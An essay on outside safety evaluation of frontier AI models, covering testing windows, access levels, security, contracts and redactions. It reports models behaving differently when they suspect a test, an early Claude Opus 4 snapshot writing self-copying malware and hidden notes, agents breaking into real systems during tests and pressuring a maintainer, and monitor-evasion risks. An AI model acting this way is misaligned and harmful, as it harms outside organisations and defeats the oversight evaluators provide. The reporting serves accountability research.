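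Having a third party assign evaluators deals with this most directly, because an evaluator has much less reason to please a developer that can't choose it. Researchers at Stanford have proposed something similar for early access, and Anthropic's proposals for legislation include a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies. Assignment works best alongside pooled funding, as in Gujarat, because an assigned evaluator that bills the developer directly may still have to negotiate over money.

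Gujarat had many auditors who could measure chimney smoke, but only a handful of organisations can test whether a frontier model is scheming. Random assignment among two or three of them would change little, and assigning an unskilled evaluator would be worse than letting the developer choose METR. Anthropic and Accenture's investment could help train more evaluators, but many of them would start their careers at a firm that sells Claude.

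## Do evaluators get enough time and access?

A quick test with ordinary access can show that a model is dangerous, but rarely that it is safe. If a model fails to break into a simulated network, for example, it may lack the skill, or the evaluator may have given it a broken tool, a confusing instruction or too few attempts. Evaluators need time and access mainly to tell these explanations apart.

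### How long do the tests last?

Developers often don't disclose how long outsiders had with a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the periods that were public as of April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, mostly from system cards and evaluators' reports, and miclchen spot-checked it. The table adds two later models. Some entries measure how long evaluators had access and others how long they worked, so small differences mean little.

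| Model | Release | Evaluator | Known testing period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" |
| o1-mini and o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
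| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work; access 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | Less than 1 week each |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI, CAISI | 8 days; 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI, CAISI | 3 working days; 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
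| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Four private red-teaming organisations | Access 23 days before the limited preview |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | UK AISI | 4 days |

The EU's Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Only GPT-5's testing period was clearly that long, since METR got access 20 weekdays before the release and used about three weeks of that time. Six months later, UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, so testing periods haven't steadily grown.

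Opus 4.6 is also the clearest case of a short testing window leaving the public without a result. Apollo received one checkpoint 12 days before the launch and another 10 days before. It concluded that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card and released the model.

In April 2025, METR complained that it had tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini "over only three weeks". OpenAI gave the figure as 15 days in its system card. Both could be right, because three working weeks contain 15 working days. OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered METR directly, but when the Financial Times reported earlier that month that OpenAI was giving testers days where they once had months, the company replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient. That answer is reasonable for tests that a computer can run and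 score, but weaker for an outsider who has to work out why an unfamiliar model failed.

OpenAI gave METR more time to test GPT-5 that summer. METR's complaint may have contributed to the change, or OpenAI may have planned further ahead because the launch was bigger.

### Why short tests miss things

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in ten attempts. An evaluator who makes five attempts has a 59% chance of seeing no success. With 50 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

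Evaluators can run many attempts at once, so even a short testing window may allow 50. It is harder to speed up the cycle of reading a failed attempt, finding out what went wrong, fixing it and trying again. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, conclude that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build tools suited to the model or rerun failed tests. Such short evaluations mostly find obvious problems. More time can also let evaluators correct faulty tests that make a model look more dangerous than it is.

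Running a test, changing something and running it again is getting slower as models work for longer. GPT-6 Astra typically needed nearly two days to get through UK AISI's Zero Energy network. In three days, an evaluator could finish one run of that length but not a second.

UK AISI needed only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, but it had already built the network, and the model succeeded. If the model had failed throughout those four days, the result would have been much harder to interpret.

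Familiarity with a developer's earlier models helps too. METR spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged it a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, which it had already studied. According to METR, that judgement relied partly on there being no important changes to the model's architecture or training incentives, something an outsider can't learn by asking the model questions.

Besides causing delay, longer tests may leave evaluators studying the wrong version of the model. The developer may keep training the model during those 20 business days, and the version it releases may differ too much from the one they tested.

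### What can an evaluator conclude from each kind of access?

An evaluator with access to only the public version learns what an ordinary user can get from the model. If the model won't explain how to grow a pathogen, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. The evaluator can find out by testing a version without safeguards. That test also gives an estimate of the harm that could follow if someone defeated the safeguards. To learn how hard they are to defeat, the evaluator has to attack the protected version as well.

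Reading the chain of thought helps an evaluator distinguish a real failure from a refusal or a deliberately poor performance. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in the chain of thought.

Fine-tuning lets an evaluator train the model on examples of the dangerous task. If the model still fails after competent training, that is much better evidence that it lacks the ability than failing when only prompted. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 when evaluating it.

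Access to a model's internals lets evaluators do two things that black-box tests can't. They can look for signs of deception that never appear in the model's output, and they can change the internals to see whether the model behaves differently.

Company documents also help evaluators judge whether the developer's own argument for safety holds up. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR read the published argument and non-public material, and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report didn't adequately support this claim, though METR wasn't claiming that the risk was high. Questioning Claude could not have produced this finding, because the fault was in Anthropic's argument.

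Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Inputs and outputs, chain of thought, versions without safeguards | Basic facts about training, a list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
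| AL2 (grey-box) | Adds fine-tuning, the probability of each possible next word, and the safeguards' responses | Adds detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Adds full access to internal activations and control over how fine-tuning works | Adds full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Cases where the release decision depends on the result |

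The EU's Code is vague, but Charnock and colleagues interpret it as requiring at least AL1. They think leading developers could already offer AL2. By their standard, almost every test in the table of testing periods was too short even for AL1.

Actual tests don't fit neatly into one access level. In 2025 the American and British institutes saw the scores Anthropic's safeguards gave their attacks, which is AL2 access, but they had about a week with Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Deeper access is less useful in a short window because evaluators need time to use it. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box testing on a closed model. OpenAI's pilot with Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, may have changed that in November.

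### Apollo's case for looking inside

Apollo Research's main argument for white-box access is that models increasingly notice when they are being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo wrote with the auditing institute Averi, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark all speculated during evaluations that they were being tested. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, it would pass and then behave worse in use.

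In a joint project, Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning to measure how much its behavior depends on whether it considers that it might be in a test. Removing passages where the model considered this raised the share of cases where it acted covertly against its instructions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the share from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers can't run this experiment.

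An outside evaluator who reads only a model's chain of thought can miss most signs that the model is aware of being tested. When Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken test awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words.

Apollo asks for access to activations, fine-tuning, the raw chain of thought and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to get access equivalent to what the developer's own staff used to test the model, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it.

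Apollo's business is testing models, and it would benefit from better access, but its case rests mostly on experiments that developers ran or took part in. Interpretation is the harder problem, because a pattern of activity that seems to represent "this is a test" may represent something else, and suppressing it can change the model in other ways. When Anthropic suppressed such patterns in two of its models, some but not all kinds of misbehaviour increased. White-box access would therefore make a clean result more convincing, but not conclusive.

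### Leaks, theft and staff time

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the whole model was soon available on a public file-sharing network, where nobody could recall it. Evaluators of closed models usually connect to the developer's servers, so they never hold a copy that could leak.

Evaluators can still lose access keys or expose sensitive data. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March 2026 and used about $600,000 of computing credit over three weeks. In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. Around the same time, it had accidentally left some sensitive model outputs accessible to outsiders. METR found no evidence that the attackers obtained these outputs or any other sensitive information. It has since hired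 a head of security and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to map the risks of each kind of access. They work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. This is part of their matrix:

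| Access given to the evaluator | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading outputs | Medium | n/a | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | n/a | Medium | High | Medium |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | n/a | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
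| Test data and results | n/a | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of a kind of access as "high" if an attack would be significantly harder without it, and "low" if it contributes little. They rate changing a model's internals as the riskiest kind overall, and asking the model questions and seeing test results as the least risky. Even asking questions can help a rival, who could train a copy of the model on the answers.

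The ratings are only indicative, and Google supported the project. They cover what someone could do with the access, not how likely an evaluator is to misuse or lose it. The matrix is therefore more useful for choosing precautions than for deciding whether to refuse access. Hurel and colleagues suggest secure computing environments, staff vetting, activity logs and credentials that expire automatically.

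Arranging access for evaluators takes work. METR's review of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no established template, and METR thanked staff at those companies for their "substantial effort". Charnock and colleagues suggest shared standards and a dedicated contact person to reduce the burden. These measures should help more with later evaluations than with the first.

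### When outside tests reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, developers got a new reason for caution, because several models attacked real organisations during outside tests.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the break-ins to an environment run by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

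In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords, reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data, and continued even after recognising that the system was real. In another, harmful software that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it realised that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

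An OpenAI model also broke into a real website during one of Irregular's tests, according to OpenAI (2026).

UK AISI's incident came from its deliberate choice to give the models internet access, so that they could work as a human attacker would, and to switch off the filters that normally block hacking. Between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

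UK AISI stopped the runs within an hour of its security alert and found no resulting harm. It also admitted that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on vigilant people rather than technical barriers.

These incidents are a strong argument for stricter conditions on outside tests. They are a poor argument for keeping tests in-house, because developers' own test environments have had problems too. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's test environment. Anthropic also found configuration mistakes in its own sandboxes (isolated environments for running models), though none led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic later said it believed its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

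Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, evaluators must now test without internet access, check the sandbox before each evaluation, tell the model what is off limits and monitor it in real time. They should also confirm that each task is solvable, since an impossible task can lead a model to look for a way around it. Anthropic conceded that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially outside ones. OpenAI promised to review its own handling of outside tests.

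### Is testing before release already too late?

When outsiders test a model just before launch, the developer has already trained and stored it, and has often used it internally for some time. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that this makes pre-launch tests inadequate as the main safeguard. Such tests suit cars and toys, where most of the danger begins when customers get the product. A powerful model can do harm earlier if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it pursues its own goals while working inside the company.

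METR thought testing before release could prevent harm by outside users, and wanted developers to keep doing it. But it also wanted them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, forecast what future models could do, improve security and monitoring, and tell the public more about how they manage unreleased models.

Events in 2026 support much of this argument. The research model that broke into a real company through Irregular's environment was unreleased, so no decision about its public launch could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 also finished too late to inform its decision to start using the model widely inside the company, though Meta's outside tests of Muse Spark finished in time.

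Testing an early checkpoint can miss abilities that the finished model gains. METR tried to partly solve this with GPT-5 by also judging whether modest further development could make the model dangerous, although it thought developers should ideally make that judgment before or during training.

Some of METR's work is no longer tied to model launches. In 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and a similar three-week exercise followed at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR reports that both exercises revealed previously unknown weaknesses. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that a traditional pre-release test can't establish whether a model has merely learned to evade its developer's monitoring.

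### Security or competition?

Security concerns explain why developers don't give outsiders copies of closed models or let them modify the models unsupervised. The RUSI ratings and the LLaMA leak support that caution. Security concerns also explain why Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests.

Security is a weaker explanation for withholding fine-tuning, the raw chain of thought or the safeguards' scores, because evaluators can use all of these while the model stays on the developer's servers, and developers have already given some of them to evaluators they trust. Commercial secrecy probably matters more. A rival could learn a lot from raw reasoning, and an evaluator who works with several companies might accidentally carry ideas between them. Developers may also call this secrecy security, but it protects the company more than the public.

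Security is the weakest explanation for the short testing periods. Most of the precautions are the same for five days of access as for 20, although longer access gives attackers more opportunities. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Opus 4.6 the following February, with no sign that Anthropic had come to trust it less. The launch schedule is a more likely reason, since a rival can use any delay to release first. But OpenAI faced much the same rivals when it gave METR four weeks with GPT-5, so competition discourages long tests without ruling them out.

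Competition also discourages testing before internal use, since a developer can't use its best model to write code or do research while it waits. But security is a reason to test first, because a dangerous model can be stolen or attack other systems from the day it exists.

Anthropic's new rules make short windows harder to defend on security grounds. Before the test begins, an evaluator now has to check the sandbox, have the model try to escape from it under supervision, and confirm that the tasks work. These steps could use up much of a window of three working days.

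## Can evaluators publish bad news?

An evaluator with plenty of time and access may still be unable to tell the public what it learned. Anyone who tests a public model without the developer's help can publish the results. But before release, evaluators depend on the developer for the model and most of what they know about it, and they usually sign a contract that limits what they can disclose.

### How a contract can change a finding

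Suppose an evaluator gives an unreleased model 200 chances to sabotage a piece of work. The model does so 12 times, and the developer's monitoring misses five of them. The evaluator concludes that the monitoring is too weak. How much of this the evaluator can publish depends on the terms it agreed to.

| Term | What it allows | What a reader might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The developer can forbid any mention of non-public information | Nothing, not even that the test took place |
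| Prior review | The developer can read the draft and comment | The full result, perhaps in milder words |
| Redaction | The developer can remove particular information | That the monitoring missed "some" sabotage |
| Delay | The developer can postpone publication | The full result, two months after the model went on sale |
| Veto | The developer can block publication | Nothing |
| Right to disclose removals | The evaluator can reveal that something is missing | That the conclusion rests on figures the evaluator can't publish |

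Developers have good reasons to want some of these terms. During prior review, an engineer may notice that someone left the monitoring switched off in the test environment, in which case the five misses don't show that the monitoring fails. A publication delay lets the developer repair the monitoring before attackers read about it.

Redaction is harder to judge because its effect depends on what counts as confidential. If a developer can remove any non-public information, it can remove nearly everything an evaluator learns inside the company, which comes close to a veto. OpenAI had this kind of power over METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Deeper access makes the problem worse because an evaluator who reads training records learns mostly confidential information, while one who only sends prompts to a public model learns little that a developer could redact.

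Evaluators with the right to disclose removals can tell readers that a report is incomplete, even if they can't publish the missing figures. Readers can then discount the conclusion or ask the developer for the evidence.

### Bad news that did appear

The harshest published advice came from Apollo Research, which in 2025 advised Anthropic not to release an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, either publicly or internally. In Apollo's tests, the snapshot tried to write self-copying malware, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, although these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic published the advice in its system card.

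Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Apollo's advice, but it was fairly easy to publish. It appeared on the day Anthropic launched a later version, in which the company said it had largely fixed the problem. If Apollo had given the same advice about the version on sale, Anthropic would have had to explain why it was ignoring that advice.

METR criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report when customers were already using the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

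METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR published two versions of its review, one of the report it originally received and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and told readers to rely on the first. If METR had published only the second, readers might not have learned how weak Anthropic's original argument was.

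METR and Redwood Research also reported the weaknesses they found in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI replied that it had patched those affecting systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

So evaluators can publish findings that embarrass a developer, but in each of these cases the developer could reply that it had fixed the fault or that the overall risk was still low. No evaluator appears to have said publicly, before a launch, that the final version was too dangerous to release. Perhaps none has ever reached that conclusion, or perhaps one did and the public never heard.

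### Why nobody can count suppressed findings

Medicine has had the same problem, and researchers have measured it. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published trials of 12 antidepressants with the trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials had appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 had never appeared, 11 had appeared in a form that made the drug look effective, and only three had appeared as negative or questionable.

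Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished trials because the FDA had a list of all of them. Nobody keeps such a list of AI evaluations. Under METR's confidentiality rules, most of its staff may not know whose unreleased models their colleagues are testing, so even they couldn't count its unpublished evaluations.

Without a list of all evaluations, readers may be unable to tell whether developers have suppressed any reports. Suppose readers can find ten reports, one of them unfavourable. If no others exist, 10% of evaluations went badly, but if developers blocked another five unfavourable reports, the figure is 40%.

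Developers can also prevent a bad finding by refusing an evaluator's request for data or keeping a subject out of scope. Because the finding is never made, it would not appear in even a complete archive of evaluators' reports.

A partial solution is to announce each evaluation when it begins. In November 2026, OpenAI, Apollo and Transluce announced their embedded pilots in advance, including the subjects and planned length. If a promised report doesn't appear, people will know to ask why.

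### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, shows how much an evaluator may concede to get rival companies to take part. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which of the company's non-public information could be published, and then wrote the public report.

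The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments. METR calls this arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier ones, under which it had to submit some reports for approval.

But the option to leave silently gave each company considerable power earlier in the process, and gave METR a reason to avoid upsetting any of the four. METR acknowledges that it offered this option partly to keep good relations with the companies, and that for the same reason it was fairly selective about which redactions to contest.

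Companies could also have METR anonymise their information. If an evaluator reported that one of four unnamed companies barely monitors its agents, the public would learn of the danger, but the careless company would share the blame with three careful ones and have less reason to improve. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, though customers and regulators would probably have found those comparisons most useful.

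METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not mark every removal. Unflagged text may therefore still be missing details that METR considered less important.

METR's admission that it left out some unflattering claims doesn't by itself show bias, because a careful writer would drop weak claims anyway. But METR doesn't say whether it also dropped flattering claims that were equally weak. If it kept those, the report would make the companies look better than the evidence supports, even if every sentence in it were true.

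The process did not prevent METR from reaching an alarming conclusion. METR found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made these deployments very hard to stop. All four companies let METR use their information to support that conclusion, which applied to the industry as a whole and did not single out any of them.

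METR wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. METR wants clearer disclosure standards next time, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Evaluators inside the company

In a September 2026 essay quoted by Gyges, Amodei proposed a closer relationship, in which embedded evaluators should check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He doesn't specify in the quoted passage who should receive the incident reports. An evaluator who reports incidents only to management is more like an internal auditor than a public check.

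Anthropic's October announcement was clearer about publication. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It would instead show this information to evaluators, who would publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic can require narrow redactions. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the company also gave the six METR staff hardware and a place to work, and has no veto over the risk analyses they publish.

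Giving up the veto was a real concession. METR published the review by Jurkovic and colleagues five days later, but under terms agreed earlier that still gave Anthropic a veto. Anthropic removed nothing, but readers know this only because Jurkovic and colleagues were free to say so.

METR published its own approach to transparency the day before Anthropic's announcement. It lets METR disclose whether a developer used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. Readers can learn more about redactions this way than they could from the *Frontier Risk Report*, because METR can reveal that a developer removed something even if METR thinks the removal was unimportant.

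Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so METR's terms don't show what Anthropic would allow a less trusted organisation to publish.

OpenAI made separate agreements with four assessors. Apollo can publish two reports and explain what it could not assess. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. This rule is useful but would be hard to enforce, because most unfavourable findings from inside a company also involve something confidential.

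Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning, and no document records that the team did so. OpenAI could keep this out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo would be allowed to disclose that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

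Transluce, by contrast, can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will work with at least one. Its report will therefore cover only released models, although OpenAI's recent safety failures have often involved unreleased ones. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is above OpenAI's management. It can also take disputes to the committee.

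Transluce will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This at least partly addresses the problem of evaluators missing findings because they were denied access.

METR's work at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.

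OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for employee interviews, disputes and disclosure periods. OpenAI can ask an assessor to delay publication.

| Arrangement in 2026 | Access | Redaction | Delay | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Final model, raw chain of thought, answers to questions | Confidential material | Not established | OpenAI had to approve the text |
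| METR, *Frontier Risk Report* | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Each company's own non-public information | One week's notice of the draft | None over the report, but companies could leave silently |
| METR, October review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Any part | Not established | Yes |
| METR embedded at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Non-public information | Not established | No |
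| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for one | Only over unconfirmed statements by employees |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask for one | Not established |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected tests and transcripts | Intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can ask for one | Only over results on internal-only models |
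| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask for one | Not established |

By 4 December, less than three weeks after the OpenAI arrangements were announced, Apollo was publicly complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as writing that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can work against their users, or whether safeguards would detect this.

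It's too early to tell who is right about the scope. But Apollo Research had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, and it was evidently willing to complain early. If Apollo had been required to stay silent until its final report, OpenAI would have had months without public pressure to widen access.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the first major result of its deeper access to Anthropic, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If each model helps build a better one, AI could improve faster than companies or governments can respond.

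METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny. The project began a month before Amodei's essay, so the essay did not prompt it.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the team shared this judgement.

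The evidence that readers can see comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

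METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the explanation.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same computing power), details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

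METR's estimates of algorithmic progress are not public, but some much weaker evidence is. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to vote on how much faster their best internal model made them at their work. The average answer in October was about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and they don't measure how fast the company's models improve.

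The redactions probably matter less for the headline number than for forecasting. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is only slightly narrower than the benchmark analysis's 1.1 to 2.9, but outsiders have no comparable substitute for the missing details about bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz regretted that Anthropic had redacted this analysis, because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

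Anthropic also limited the study itself, dropping a planned check midway through of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. Because METR disclosed the change, readers at least know that nobody outside Anthropic checked this division.

The assessment is only a modest test of whether Anthropic would allow an evaluator to publish bad news. AP (2026) reported the main estimate the same day, and many people found it alarming. But Amodei had already cited the acceleration as a reason to slow down, so METR's result supported his argument. Anthropic also broadly agrees with the conclusions.

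### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR published its parallel review of the August risk report the same day, and it was less convenient for Anthropic. METR agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had also seen a private version of the risk report. The public version stated that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa writes, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

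Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two", which was accurate but hid how close the estimate was to two. METR could not have discovered this by testing a public model, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the team, went further in her own essay. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying she thought Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, based on her reading of the assessment and the company's policy. METR's staff can evidently disagree with Anthropic publicly, in stronger terms than METR uses in its formal review.

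### Are the redactions justified?

Anthropic says it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, made this argument publicly and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is consistent with Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, because rivals would probably use Anthropic's best methods for speeding up research if it published them.

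But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead. A company that cared only about competition would have removed much the same evidence, so outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. Removing evidence that showed a safety failure but was of no use to a rival would be more revealing. METR has reported no such case.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, wrote to Anthropic about the report and asked for the evidence behind the explanation. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted version. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

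Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that the risk of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the material, but not to withhold it from a committee that would keep it private. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the better argument about publication. Anthropic may reasonably worry about leaks from a committee of politicians, but it has already shown the evidence to METR, a small nonprofit that hackers have targeted. If leaks are the concern, UK AISI officials, who already handle Anthropic's secrets, could perhaps examine the evidence for the committee. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

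Cotra had argued in September that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their judgements. Outside scientists could then check an evaluator's interpretation, although they would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated competently, and a developer can more easily get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Publishing the evidence also involves scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less than company staff from faster progress.

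Cotra cited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack as a good example. METR did not publish its prompts or code, but it described its methods, and Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. Six weeks later, METR's assessment of Anthropic fell well short of that standard. This may be because the Hugging Face report covered a past attack, while the assessment covered how quickly Anthropic improves its models, which is what its rivals most want to know.

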